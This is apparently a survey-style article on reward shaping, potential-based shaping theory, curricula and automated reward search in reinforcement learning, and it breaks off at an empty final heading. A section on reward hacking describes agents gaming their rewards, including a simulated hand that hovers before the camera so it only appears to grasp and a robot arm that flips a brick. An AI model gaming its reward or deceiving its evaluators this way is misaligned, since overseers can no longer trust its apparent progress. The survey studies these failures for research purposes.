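# Automatic reward modelling and reward shaping in reinforcement learning, and why these methods remain rare in practice

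## The basic ideas of rewards, shaping and curricula

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Researchers have used it to beat the best human players at Go, to control helicopters and to teach language models to solve mathematics problems. In each case, someone had to decide what earns reward and which tasks the program should practise on. Both decisions take skill and work, and since the 1990s researchers have proposed many methods for automating them.

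Most practitioners still make both decisions by hand or by a simple rule. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* describes the usual way of designing rewards as an ad hoc search, in which an expert keeps adjusting the reward until the results improve, and a survey of 24 practitioners found the same habit. Automatic methods have decades of research behind them but are still little used, especially in robotics and control. Language models are an exception. Their developers routinely train a second model to score answers and use its scores as the reward, and they increasingly train on software-generated environments.

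### A robot, a block and a box

When a robot arm learns to put a block in a box, the arm is the *agent*, and the table, block and box are its *environment*. The environment's *state* at any moment includes the angles of the joints and the position of the block. The agent picks an *action*, such as a speed for each joint. The environment then moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions. The policy is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's weights. An *episode* is one attempt, from the starting position to success or a time limit.

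The agent tries to maximise its *return*, the sum of rewards over the episode, with later rewards counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 when the block lands in the box and 0 at every other step, and that γ is 0.99. Success after 50 steps gives a return of about 0.61, and success after 100 steps gives about 0.37. The faster policy scores higher even though the reward has no term for speed.

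### Why sparse reward stalls learning

A *sparse* reward comes only at rare events, such as success. A *dense* reward comes at most steps. For example, the robot might receive a small penalty at every step, proportional to the distance between block and box. A sparse reward can reward exactly what the designer wants, but an untrained robot moves more or less at random, so it hardly ever puts a block in the box and receives the reward.

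Suppose a robot arm moving at random succeeds once in 10,000 episodes. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) gave a simulated arm 7.5 seconds per episode for a similar task, stacking one Lego brick on another. At that pace, a real arm would average about 21 hours between successes. The 9,999 failures teach it almost nothing, because learning algorithms make actions more likely when those actions led to better returns than the alternatives did. If every episode returned zero, there is nothing to compare. An algorithm that updates the policy after every 100 episodes would find no success in about 99 updates out of 100. Even when an update includes a success, a single reward at the end of a long episode does not show which of the many earlier actions mattered.

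In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) built a toy problem that isolates the difficulty. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent gets −1 at every step until the row matches a target. A row of 40 bits has about a trillion settings, so beyond that length the agent receives only −1. In practice, a standard algorithm reached its limit much earlier, at 13 bits. They argue that bonuses for visiting unfamiliar states do not help here, because the agent already visits many different states and there are too many to explore.

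The Lego experiments by Popov and colleagues show roughly which tasks can be learned from a reward for success alone. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, their robot arm learned to grasp a brick and to stack a brick it already held, but it never learned to do one after the other. Random movement sometimes produces a grasp, but practically never a grasp followed by a stack.

Language models have the same problem. In a common training procedure, the model writes a group of G answers to one problem, a checker marks each right or wrong, and the algorithm reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. If all the answers are wrong, or all are right, the update is zero. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) gives the probability of such a group as pᴳ + (1−p)ᴳ, where p is the model's chance of solving the problem. If that chance is one in 10,000 and the group has 16 answers, the probability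 is 99.8%. The paper also shows that the size of the update is at most a constant times √(p(1−p)), so problems that the model almost never or almost always solves produce small updates and waste computation. The square root is 0.5 for a problem that the model solves half the time and 0.01 for the one-in-10,000 problem.

Measured rates are less extreme but still a problem. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) found that 83% of attempts earned no reward and 74% of groups gave no signal. If the failures were spread evenly across the exercises, fewer than half of the groups would have had uniform rewards, even with only four answers per group. The failures must therefore be concentrated on exercises the model can barely do. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a harder case, in which a 14-billion-parameter model trained on SWE-bench, a collection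 of real software bugs. Only about 5% of its attempts passed any test. Earlier fixes had made the run stable, but the model learned no new bug-fixing skills, and its average reward was about 0.196 at step 16 and 0.181 at step 146.

### Adding to the reward, replacing it, or changing the tasks

A designer with this problem can add something to the reward, replace the reward, or keep the reward and change the tasks. Bahrpeyma (2026) makes similar distinctions in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* and uses the term *reward shaping* only for adding to the reward. In reward shaping, the agent trains on R + F, where R is the task's own reward and F is the added term, but the designer still judges the result by R alone.

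Popov and colleagues shaped the reward for their brick-stacking arm by hand. The arm earned 0.125 for bringing its fingers to the brick, 0.25 for holding the brick at least three centimetres above the table and 1 for the finished stack. With only the grasping bonus added, the arm learned to grasp, but slowly. Adding the reaching bonus made it learn to grasp much sooner, but it learned to stack only when they added terms that rose smoothly as the fingers neared the brick and as the brick neared its place. In automatic shaping, software does this tuning. It may derive the shaping reward F from the agent's own estimates of how promising each state is, or adjust the weights of several terms according to measured success. A person still supplies the task reward R, and often the components of F as well.

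Generic recipes for F can fail. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried several rewards based on the distance between object and goal on three simulated tasks (pushing a box, sliding a puck and picking up a box), and none of the rewards worked on any task. They suggest two causes: reducing the distance is a different objective from ending within a given radius of the goal, and a penalty for moving the object the wrong way can teach a clumsy arm not to touch it at all, which they saw in some runs. They tried only simple forms of shaping, so the result doesn't show that shaping fails in general. But it suggests that good shaping requires knowledge of the particular task, which an automatic method would have to find for itself.

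Replacement drops R from training. The usual substitute is a *reward model*, a trained model that scores behaviour, and it is the natural choice when nobody can write R down. For example, a few lines of code can check whether a block is in a box, but not whether an answer is helpful. The reward model does the scoring automatically, but it learns from a person's judgements, such as which of two attempts is better. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes this as learning what to achieve separately from learning how to achieve it. The paper states openly that the approach assumes judging an outcome is easier than producing it for many tasks. Other substitutes come from an automated search over reward functions or from a language model that writes reward code. For these, a person supplies a description of the task, a measure of success, or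 both.

Changing the tasks leaves R as it is but lets the agent receive reward more often. The robot could begin with the block in its gripper, right above the box, and start from further back as it improves. Such an ordering of tasks is a *curriculum*. Popov and colleagues found that the choice of starting points can determine whether the agent learns. With a reward given only for success, their arm still failed when some episodes began with the brick in hand. It succeeded when episodes began at random points along the path of a controller that could already do the task. The arm then learned the full task within one million steps, compared with up to ten million when it used a shaped reward and the ordinary start. This approach requires a controller or human demonstrator that can already do the task.

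People almost always design curricula by hand, as Andrychowicz and colleagues remarked in 2017. Automatic methods use a *generator*, a model that proposes goals, training levels or problems of a suitable difficulty. A person still supplies the space of possible tasks and, in most cases, a *verifier*, which checks whether the agent completed a task.

Hindsight Experience Replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues proposed, belongs to none of these groups, and nothing in it learns to design rewards or tasks. After each episode, it stores the attempt a second time as though the block's final position had been the goal, so a failure to reach one spot becomes a success at reaching another. With this simple rule, the algorithm whose limit had been 13 bits solved 50, and the simulated arm learned all three tasks almost perfectly from success-only reward, though for picking up the box, half of its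 training episodes began with the box already in its grip. The rule requires tasks in which any outcome counts as some possible goal, which is true of positions on a table but not of a wrong proof.

### The task metric and reward hacking

Once a designer has shaped or replaced the reward, the agent trains on a different quantity from the *task metric*, which is the measure the designer cares about. Here, the task metric is the share of episodes that end with the block in the box. A rising training reward is only weak evidence of progress on the task, because the reward may rise while the task metric stays flat. Successes are easy to count in this example, but Leike and colleagues point out that for many real tasks the objective exists only in the user's intentions. The gap between the reward and the objective is then hard to measure.

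*Reward hacking* means earning high reward in a way the designer did not intend. In a well-known case, one version of the Lego arm's grasping reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, and the arm learned to flip the brick over instead of lifting it. Popov and colleagues also found subtler cases. In one, the arm held on to the brick and never stacked it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) had gathered around 60 examples from many projects in *Specification gaming*, another name for reward hacking.

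Agents can also exploit rewards based on human feedback. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand, trained on such feedback, that learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. Sparse rewards are vulnerable as well. In one experiment, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) rewarded a model for any output that contained a target sequence. This favours rambling until the sequence appears, so the experimenters added a length penalty.

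Skalse and colleagues formally defined the idea in 2022. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) restates it, a proxy reward is *hackable* if it ranks some policy strictly above another while the true reward ranks that policy strictly below the other. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) describes an unhackable proxy as one for which a gain in expected proxy return can never lower the true return. This is a demanding standard, and a reward that fails it may still be usable. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* notes that hackability alone does not determine whether the trained policy is good, poor or disastrous.

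### Early origins

Shaping is the oldest of these ideas. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a technique inspired by animal training. Bahrpeyma traces it from B. F. Skinner's work on conditioning in 1938 to Dorigo and Colombetti's work on training physical robots in 1998.

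Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, observed that reinforcement learning theory takes the reward as given. They searched automatically over reward functions and ranked each by how well an agent trained on it scored on a separate measure of fitness. This approach became known as the optimal reward problem. In one small simulated world, only eating raised fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The best of 3,240 candidate rewards penalised thirst, although drinking did not directly raise fitness. So training on a reward that differs from the task metric can help, even when the metric is easy to write down.

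In *POWERPLAY*, Schmidhuber (2011) addressed the other decision, the choice of tasks, by proposing a system that invents its own. PowerPlay searches over pairs, each consisting of a new task and a change to the current problem solver. It accepts the first pair that meets three conditions: the old solver fails at the new task, the changed solver succeeds at it, and the changed solver can still do every task accepted so far. It then repeats the search. Because it favours pairs that take little computation to describe and check, it tends to choose the simplest task the current solver can't yet do. The new task may also be to do an old one faster or with less memory. Schmidhuber argues that the freedom to pick an easy task can shorten the wait between improvements, even though searching over pairs looks harder than searching only for a solver for a given task.

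The first two conditions exclude tasks that the solver has mastered and tasks that it cannot yet learn, which are also useless under the wasted-group formula. The ban on forgetting takes the most computation to check, because any change to the solver might damage an old skill. To reduce this work, Schmidhuber proposed recording which parts of the solver each task relies on and re-testing only the tasks that a change affects.

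In *First Experiments with PowerPlay*, Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2012) ran the method on a small neural network that steered a window of vision across a photograph of the city of Lugano. In eight hours on a standard PC, it invented and learned 67 different sequences of movements, none of which had a practical use. Schmidhuber listed the greedy search as a drawback, since a system that always takes the easiest new task may collect small skills and put off the hard ones. He also left open when self-invented tasks speed up learning on the tasks that people set.

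## Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Jette Randløv trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. At each step the agent received the bicycle's lean, the angle of its handlebars, and how fast both were changing. It then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to lean. The only reward was a penalty for falling over. Randløv (1998) reports in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* that the agent fell about 500 times on average before it could stay upright for 1,000 seconds.

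Getting the bicycle to a particular place was harder. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, added a reward for riding towards the goal but no penalty for riding away from it. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their description of the agent riding in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. The agent earned reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and lost none on the rest.

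### Paying for changes in potential

A corridor of four cells, numbered 0 to 3, reproduces the problem. The agent starts in cell 0 and can step forwards or backwards. Reaching cell 3 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and γ is 0.9. Walking straight to the goal takes three steps, so the return is 0.9² = 0.81. If the designer adds a bonus of 1 for every forward step, the same walk yields 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 in bonuses and 0.81 for the goal, or 3.52 in total. An agent that moves back and forth forever between cells 0 and 1 gets the bonus on every other step, for a return of 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … ≈ 5.26, so training on this reward teaches the agent to avoid the goal.

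Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that cannot do this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and the shaping reward for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In potential-based shaping, a step to a state with much higher potential Φ earns a positive shaping reward, and the step back earns a negative one. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts this method, which rewards increases in Φ, with direct shaping, which gives the value of Φ itself as a reward at each step.

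To see why this is safe, take an agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ. The discounted sum of its shaping rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Multiplying out the brackets gives

−Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

The agent collects γΦ(s₁) when it arrives in s₁ and gives back the same amount when it leaves. Every intermediate potential cancels this way, leaving a sum of γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the episode ends in sₙ, the designer sets the potential of that state to zero and the first term disappears. If the task never ends, the first term goes to zero as γⁿ does, provided the potentials are bounded. In both cases the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did.

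So shaping lowers the return of every policy by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. A policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is therefore also nearly optimal for the task. When the starting state is random, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives the reduction in return as the expected potential of the starting state.

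In the corridor, let Φ be the cell number, except at the goal, where it is zero. The step into cell 1 gives a reward of 0.9, and the step into cell 2 gives 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8. The last step gives 1 for reaching the goal minus the potential of 2, or −1. The discounted total is 0.9 + 0.72 − 0.81 = 0.81. The shuttling agent receives 0.9 for each forward step and −1 for each backward step. The backward step comes one step later, so its reward is discounted to −0.9 and each round trip adds up to zero.

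| Behaviour | Task reward only | +1 per forward step | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | 0.81 | 3.52 | 0.81 |
| Shuttle between cells 0 and 1 | 0 | 5.26 | 0 |

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, any other transformation may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. Other shaping can still be harmless, though people sometimes read the result as ruling this out. A forward bonus of 0.25 would be harmless in this corridor, because the agent would still do best by going to the goal. The limit for a harmless bonus is about 0.27 here, but it drops to about 0.02 if γ rises to 0.99. A designer needs to know such details to pick a safe bonus, but not to use a potential.

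### What makes a potential useful

The theorem holds for any potential, including a useless one. The ideal choice is the *optimal value function*, which gives the best return available from each state. In the corridor its values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for cells 0, 1 and 2. With these as potentials, every correct step gives a reward of exactly 0, including the step into the goal, while a step back gives −0.17 from cell 1 and −0.19 from cell 2. The agent can then tell a good action from a bad one by its immediate reward. A designer who knew these values would not need to train the agent, so in practice the potential is an estimate. Klassen describes an estimate that Ng and colleagues tried on a grid where each move succeeded about 80% of the time. They divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to estimate the number of steps left, and used the negative of that as the potential.

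Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that such a potential amounts to a set of initial guesses for the *Q-values*. Many algorithms keep a table of these values, where Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s. After each step, one such algorithm, Q-learning, moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards a target, which is the reward just received plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state.

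Wiewiora compared a learner that starts with zeros in its table and receives the shaping reward with one that receives no shaping but starts every entry for state s at Φ(s). Suppose both step from cell 0 to cell 1, with Φ again equal to the cell number. The shaped learner receives 0.9 and values the next cell at 0, so its target is 0.9. The other learner receives 0 and values the next cell at 1, which discounts to 0.9, so its target is also 0.9. Both learners' entries for cell 0 start at zero, so both get the same correction. Wiewiora proved by induction that the corrections stay equal as long as the learners have the same experiences. The two tables therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so any rule that compares Q-values within a state picks the same actions from either table.

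A designer using a table can therefore write the potential into the initial values and skip the shaping reward. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming the same equivalence for neural networks, where a designer can't simply fill in the starting values. Wiewiora's result also shows how a potential can do harm. In tasks where the agent must find a goal, initial values that are too low can make the time to the first success grow exponentially with the number of states and actions, while in a deterministic environment, the time grows only polynomially if the values are too high.

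### Potentials that change during training

The designer does not have to fix Φ in advance. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the potential may change while the agent learns, as long as each step uses the versions in force at the time:

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

Here k counts the agent's steps. The cancellation works as before, because each step adds γΦₖ₊₁(s′) and the next step subtracts the same version of the potential. Bahrpeyma points out that fading the shaping out by multiplying F by a shrinking weight w breaks this cancellation, because the potential is added at one weight and subtracted at another. The weight has to go inside the potential, which gives γwₖ₊₁Φ(s′) − wₖΦ(s).

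If the potential Φ is allowed to change, software can learn it during training. The ideal potential is the optimal value function, so the agent's own estimate of that function is an obvious candidate. In 2010 Grześ and Kudenko had the agent learn values over a simplified version of the state space and used them as potentials in the full one. In 2025 Adamczyk and colleagues proposed bootstrapped shaping, which uses the agent's current value estimate directly. They proved that the method converges when values are stored in a table, and reported faster training across the Atari suite, a standard collection of video games.

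These methods need no expert, but they bring in no outside knowledge. If the agent has never reached the goal, its estimates contain no information about where the goal is, so a potential based on them cannot be expected to help a robot arm that has never stacked a brick. There is also a feedback loop, because the estimates determine the shaping reward and are then updated from experience shaped by it. Bahrpeyma notes that the proofs for the tabular case do not establish how this loop behaves with neural networks.

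Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, get the missing knowledge from a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. Their software gives the model two camera images from training and a short description of the goal, and asks which image is closer to the goal. A network then learns to score images so that the preferred image in a pair tends to score higher. The software scales each score to between 0 and 0.9 and uses it as the potential, with zero for terminal states. Because the potential stays below the goal reward of 1, the agent still receives a positive reward for entering the goal. In the corridor, where the potential rose to 2, the agent received −1 on reaching the goal. The theorem permits that, but the negative reward can discourage the agent from returning to the goal early in training.

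Müller and Kudenko tested the method on seven simulated robot tasks, such as pressing a button and opening a microwave, with two small models of 8 and 16 billion parameters. The models' accuracy on test images was low, ranging from 48% to 75%, compared with 49.5% for always choosing the first image. The larger model chose the second image at least 80% of the time. Even so, agents learned faster than with the sparse reward on all seven tasks, though only slightly faster on the two where the labels were no better than chance. On the button task, where accuracy was 59%, they also learned faster than with a hand-designed dense reward.

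Müller and Kudenko compared their method with RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that learns the same kind of score but uses it directly as reward. When they added RL-VLM-F's score to the sparse reward, it did about as well as their own method on two of five tasks and interfered with learning on the other three. Both methods relied on labels that could be wrong, but only using the score directly as reward could make a worse policy earn the most reward.

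It is less clear how much of the gain came from the accuracy of the model's labels. In a further test, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with an artificial labeller whose accuracy they could set. More accurate labels led to faster learning, but even when every label was wrong, agents started slowly and eventually outperformed those trained on the sparse reward alone. Müller and Kudenko suggest that the shaping may have made exploration more efficient even when it pointed away from the goal. Bahrpeyma also lists the method's guarantee as claimed but not verified. The software periodically recalculates old rewards with the newest potential, a step the 2012 theorem does not cover.

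### Advice about actions, and a proof that failed

People often know what the agent should do without being able to score every state. For example, an expert might want to reward any step right or down on a grid whose goal is in the bottom right corner. Simply adding a bonus for those steps could lead the agent to go in circles. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) proposed a way to turn any advice into a potential automatically.

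Their potential Φ(s, a) depends on the action as well as the state. The agent learns it as a second table of values, using the negative of the advice reward A. When such a table has settled, its entries satisfy, on average,

Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

where a′ is the next action. Rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a), so the potential-based term pays what the expert asked for. They also claimed that the best policy would not change if Φ started at zero. On a 20-by-20 grid, an agent that received the advice as a plain bonus got worse over time, while an agent using their method learned much faster than one without advice.

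These two claims are hard to reconcile. If the shaping ends up adding all of A to the reward, the agent is training on R + A, and the best policy for R + A can differ from the best policy for R. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), which Harutyunyan co-authored, located the error in the proof.

A potential over states shifts all the Q-values in a state by the same amount, so it does not affect which action looks best. A potential over actions shifts them by different amounts, so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before comparing them. The 2015 proof used the initial potential for this correction, which left the Q-values unchanged because that potential was zero. Behboudian and colleagues showed that this is valid only for the agent's first action. After that, the correction has to use the current potential, which has moved away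 from zero.

The original experiments had tested only good advice, which hid the problem. Behboudian and colleagues used a grid of four cells and an expert who rewarded moves away from the goal. The 2015 method never settled on the shortest route, even with more exploration. With the right correction, the agent found that route, but good advice now slowed learning. Rewarding an action makes its potential more and more negative. The correction therefore subtracts more than the earlier shaping had added, which discourages the action the expert recommended.

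Their alternative, *policy invariant explicit shaping*, leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns ordinary Q-values for the task and a separate table for the advice. It chooses actions using the sum of the two, with a weight on the advice that falls to zero during training. The agent learned faster with good advice and recovered from bad advice. But the experimenters chose how fast the weight fell to suit the advice, making it fall ten times more slowly for good advice than for bad. Someone who doesn't know how good the advice is would have to guess the speed or try several.

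### Novelty and curiosity bonuses

Researchers also use automatic rewards that are not tied to a particular goal. A novelty bonus rewards the agent for reaching states it has seldom visited. A curiosity bonus rewards it for reaching situations that a network predicts badly. Both bonuses usually shrink as the agent explores, and both can lead it to rewards it would never find by moving randomly. But in general they are not differences of potentials, so they can change which policy is best. An endless source of surprise, such as a screen showing random noise, has the same effect as the forward bonus in the corridor.

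Forbes and colleagues have proposed three corrections, which Bahrpeyma compares. One, Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (2024), adds bonuses during the episode and subtracts their expected total at the last step. Another, Generalized Reward Matching (2024), allows earlier subtractions, as long as they cancel every bonus by the end of the episode. In small grid worlds with sparse rewards, agents with uncorrected bonuses settled on worse policies, and the corrections prevented this. Both methods require episodes that end and bonuses that don't depend on the agent's later actions.

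Discounting makes a deduction count for less the later it comes, so it has to be larger than the bonus it cancels. With γ at 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 after 1,000 steps takes a deduction of about 23,000, and a reward of that size can easily destabilise a neural network's training.

The third correction, from *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), adjusts the bonus at every step and does not need episodes to end. It uses the agent's estimates of how much task reward each action will bring. If an action looks worse than the agent's usual behaviour, the method cuts the bonus until the action no longer scores higher overall. If the action looks at least as good, the method raises the bonus where necessary so that the action does not score lower. The method kept the benefit of curiosity on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very sparse rewards, where the earlier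 corrections did no better than an agent without bonuses. The guarantee assumes that training ends in a stable policy, and the method depends on learned estimates that can be wrong.

Lidayan and colleagues (2025) accept a weaker guarantee in exchange for fewer restrictions. They define the potential over everything the agent has experienced so far. If that potential only rises and has an upper limit, its influence eventually becomes negligible, and the shaped policy gets arbitrarily close to the best return. They do not establish how long that takes.

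### Where deep learning systems break the guarantee

Ng and colleagues' theorem applies to the decision problem itself, and common components of the deep learning systems used to solve it can undo the cancellation. Bahrpeyma singles out replay buffers and reward normalisation, where practice often diverges from theory.

A *replay buffer* stores past steps so that the algorithm can learn from each one many times. If the potential is also being learned, the stored shaping rewards go out of date. Suppose Φ equalled the cell number when the agent walked the corridor, and has since doubled. If the program uses the new potential for the cell the agent entered but the old one for the cell it left, the step from cell 1 to cell 2 earns 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6, and the step back earns 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2. A round trip then earns 2.42 after discounting, which gives the agent a reason to go in circles again.

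Recalculating both terms with the current potential avoids this, and the same round trip then loses 0.38. Müller and Kudenko recalculate the stored rewards in this way after each update. The agent is therefore training on a properly shaped reward at each moment, but the reward changes with every update, so over the whole run the agent faces a series of different problems that share the same best policy. Neither theorem establishes whether a network trained on this series settles on that policy. Bahrpeyma suggests updating the potential less often than the value estimates, or computing it from a slower-moving copy of the value network, but presents both as untested precautions.

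Terminal states must have a potential of zero, a requirement that is easier to meet but just as easy to forget. Suppose cell 1 of the corridor has a side door that ends the episode and gives no reward, and a learned potential gives the door a value of 2. An agent that leaves through it keeps 0.9² × 2 = 1.62, because no later step subtracts the potential. The goal still returns only 0.81, so the agent does better by leaving through the door. A network will not learn to output exactly zero for terminal states, so the programmer has to set the value explicitly, as Müller and Kudenko do.

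Many systems also rescale rewards to keep the numbers manageable. Dividing every reward by the same positive constant leaves the best policy unchanged. But programs often divide by a running estimate of how much rewards vary, and this scale may change between the step that adds a potential and the step that subtracts it, so the two may not cancel. Clipping rewards to the range from −1 to 1 can reverse the ranking of policies. If Φ is twice the cell number, the corridor's shaped returns before clipping are still 0.81 for walking straight to the goal and 0 for shuttling. After clipping, the straight walk returns 1.09, while walking to cell 1 and then shuttling between cells 1 and 2 returns 1.47.

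### Learning speed

Even with a perfect implementation, the theorem guarantees only that the best policies stay the same, not that an agent will find one quickly. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the speed depends on how the designer defines the potential. In theory, adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state should make no difference, because it changes every return by the same amount. But Bahrpeyma reports that it measurably improved results in deep learning experiments. Wiewiora's equivalence suggests that this happens because the constant acts like a change in the initial values, which affects whether untried actions look promising.

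There is much less theory about how shaping affects learning speed than about when it preserves the best policy. In 2003 Laud and DeJong proposed measuring the *reward horizon*, the number of decisions between an action and a reward that is informative about it. Good shaping shortens this horizon. They showed that when the horizon is short, learning time grows polynomially with the size of a critical region of the state space, which may be far smaller than the whole space.

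*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta et al., 2022) analyses *sample complexity*, the amount of experience an agent needs to learn. It adds shaped rewards to an exploration method based on novelty, proves that particular choices of shaping reduce the experience required, and characterises the class of problems in which this happens. The gains practitioners see can therefore have a mathematical basis, but the analysis covers a specific algorithm and specific kinds of shaping. It does not show that an arbitrary potential will help, and the experiments with misleading advice and wrong labels show that a bad one can slow an agent down.

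A practitioner therefore still has to run the agent to find out whether a potential is useful. Some methods automate this by adjusting the shaping weights in an outer loop according to measured performance. Bahrpeyma classified a selection of 21 adaptive shaping methods. Six choose their shaping by measured performance and six preserve the best policy exactly, but none does both.

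## Learning a reward function in an outer loop

An outer loop automates the trial and error of reward design. It trains an agent on a candidate reward, scores the agent on the task metric, and uses the score to choose or adjust the next candidate. Unlike potential-based shaping, it doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same, so it relies on the score to reject rewards that teach the agent the wrong behavior.

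### The optimal reward problem

The optimal reward problem, as Singh and colleagues stated it, has four ingredients: a learning agent, a set of candidate rewards, a distribution of environments, and a fitness function F, which is the task metric. For each candidate r, the agent starts afresh in a randomly drawn environment and learns from r for a fixed lifetime, which produces a history h of everything it did. The optimal reward is

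r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

where E averages over the environments and over chance events. F scores the whole lifetime, so a reward that teaches the right behaviour too slowly does badly. A follow-up by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), points out that the optimal reward can never do worse than rewarding fitness directly, provided that the fitness-based reward is among the candidates.

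The hungry-thirsty gridworld shows how an agent can do better with a reward other than fitness. The world is a six-by-six grid with internal walls, food in one corner and water in another. The food and water corners change between lifetimes, which last 75,000 steps each. Eating relieves hunger for one step, which adds one point of fitness, but the agent can't eat while thirsty. Drinking relieves thirst, which then returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

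The best reward function gave −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, 1.0 when it was only thirsty, and 0.5 when it was neither. An agent rewarded only for eating could in principle learn to drink, because its algorithm, Q-learning, finds the best policy given unlimited experience. But that agent gets no reward for a drink until it has crossed the grid and eaten, and the algorithm has to pass the credit back along the route. With the thirst penalty, a drink immediately raises a hungry agent's reward by 0.04 per step. Thirst returns after ten steps on average, so the drink is worth about 0.4 before discounting, somewhat less than a meal.

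Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow range of penalties beat the best reward that ignored thirst. Some other rewards kept the agent free of thirst much more of the time, but then it ate too rarely. The forward bonus in the corridor carries the same danger. Here, the search found a safe penalty by trying many sizes.

The best reward also compensated for a weakness in the learner. The agent's Q-values started near zero, so small negative rewards made familiar actions look worse than untried ones, which encouraged exploration. Singh and colleagues suggest that this is why rewards limited to zero and positive values did very poorly. An agent that explored well by other means might need a different reward. More generally, Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010) that when an agent is limited in its ability to achieve its goals, the designer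 can benefit from giving it goals that differ from the designer's own.

In a second experiment, the agent had to open boxes to find food, but the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of its 20,000-step lifetime, so no behaviour could raise fitness in that period. The best reward nevertheless gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise, so the agent practised opening boxes before the food appeared. An agent with the best fitness-based reward could only start learning the connection between boxes and food once the food appeared.

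### From exhaustive search to gradients

Singh and colleagues found these rewards by testing every candidate on a coarse grid of values. The box experiment had 54,000 candidates. Running each for 20,000 steps in 200 sampled environments takes 216 billion steps, and they repeated this for several learning rates and exploration rates. Each extra feature in the reward multiplies the number of candidates.

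Evolutionary search tests only some of the possible reward functions. It keeps the rewards whose agents score well, alters or recombines them, and tests the results. In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) evolved small programs that compute a reward from the state, so the search could discover which features mattered. In *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019) instead tuned the parameters of hand-written rewards. They trained populations of agents on four simulated robot tasks with two learning algorithms, and the gains were largest on the more complex tasks. Evolution treats the learner as a black box, so it works with any learning algorithm, and different machines can train the agents in parallel. But each candidate still requires a training run and yields only a single score, which doesn't show how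 to improve the reward. Later systems use a language model to propose changes to the reward.

A gradient shows how a small change in each reward parameter affects the score. Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, computed the gradient of fitness with respect to the reward from a trajectory of experience. Sorg and colleagues updated the reward during a single lifetime and proved that their method converges. Their agents plan ahead using the reward, which directly determines their actions, so adjusting the reward is a way of adjusting the policy. Their method therefore generalises a standard policy gradient, the usual rule for improving a policy from sampled returns. When an agent learns from the reward instead, changing the reward affects its behaviour only through later learning updates.

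### Differentiating through a learning update

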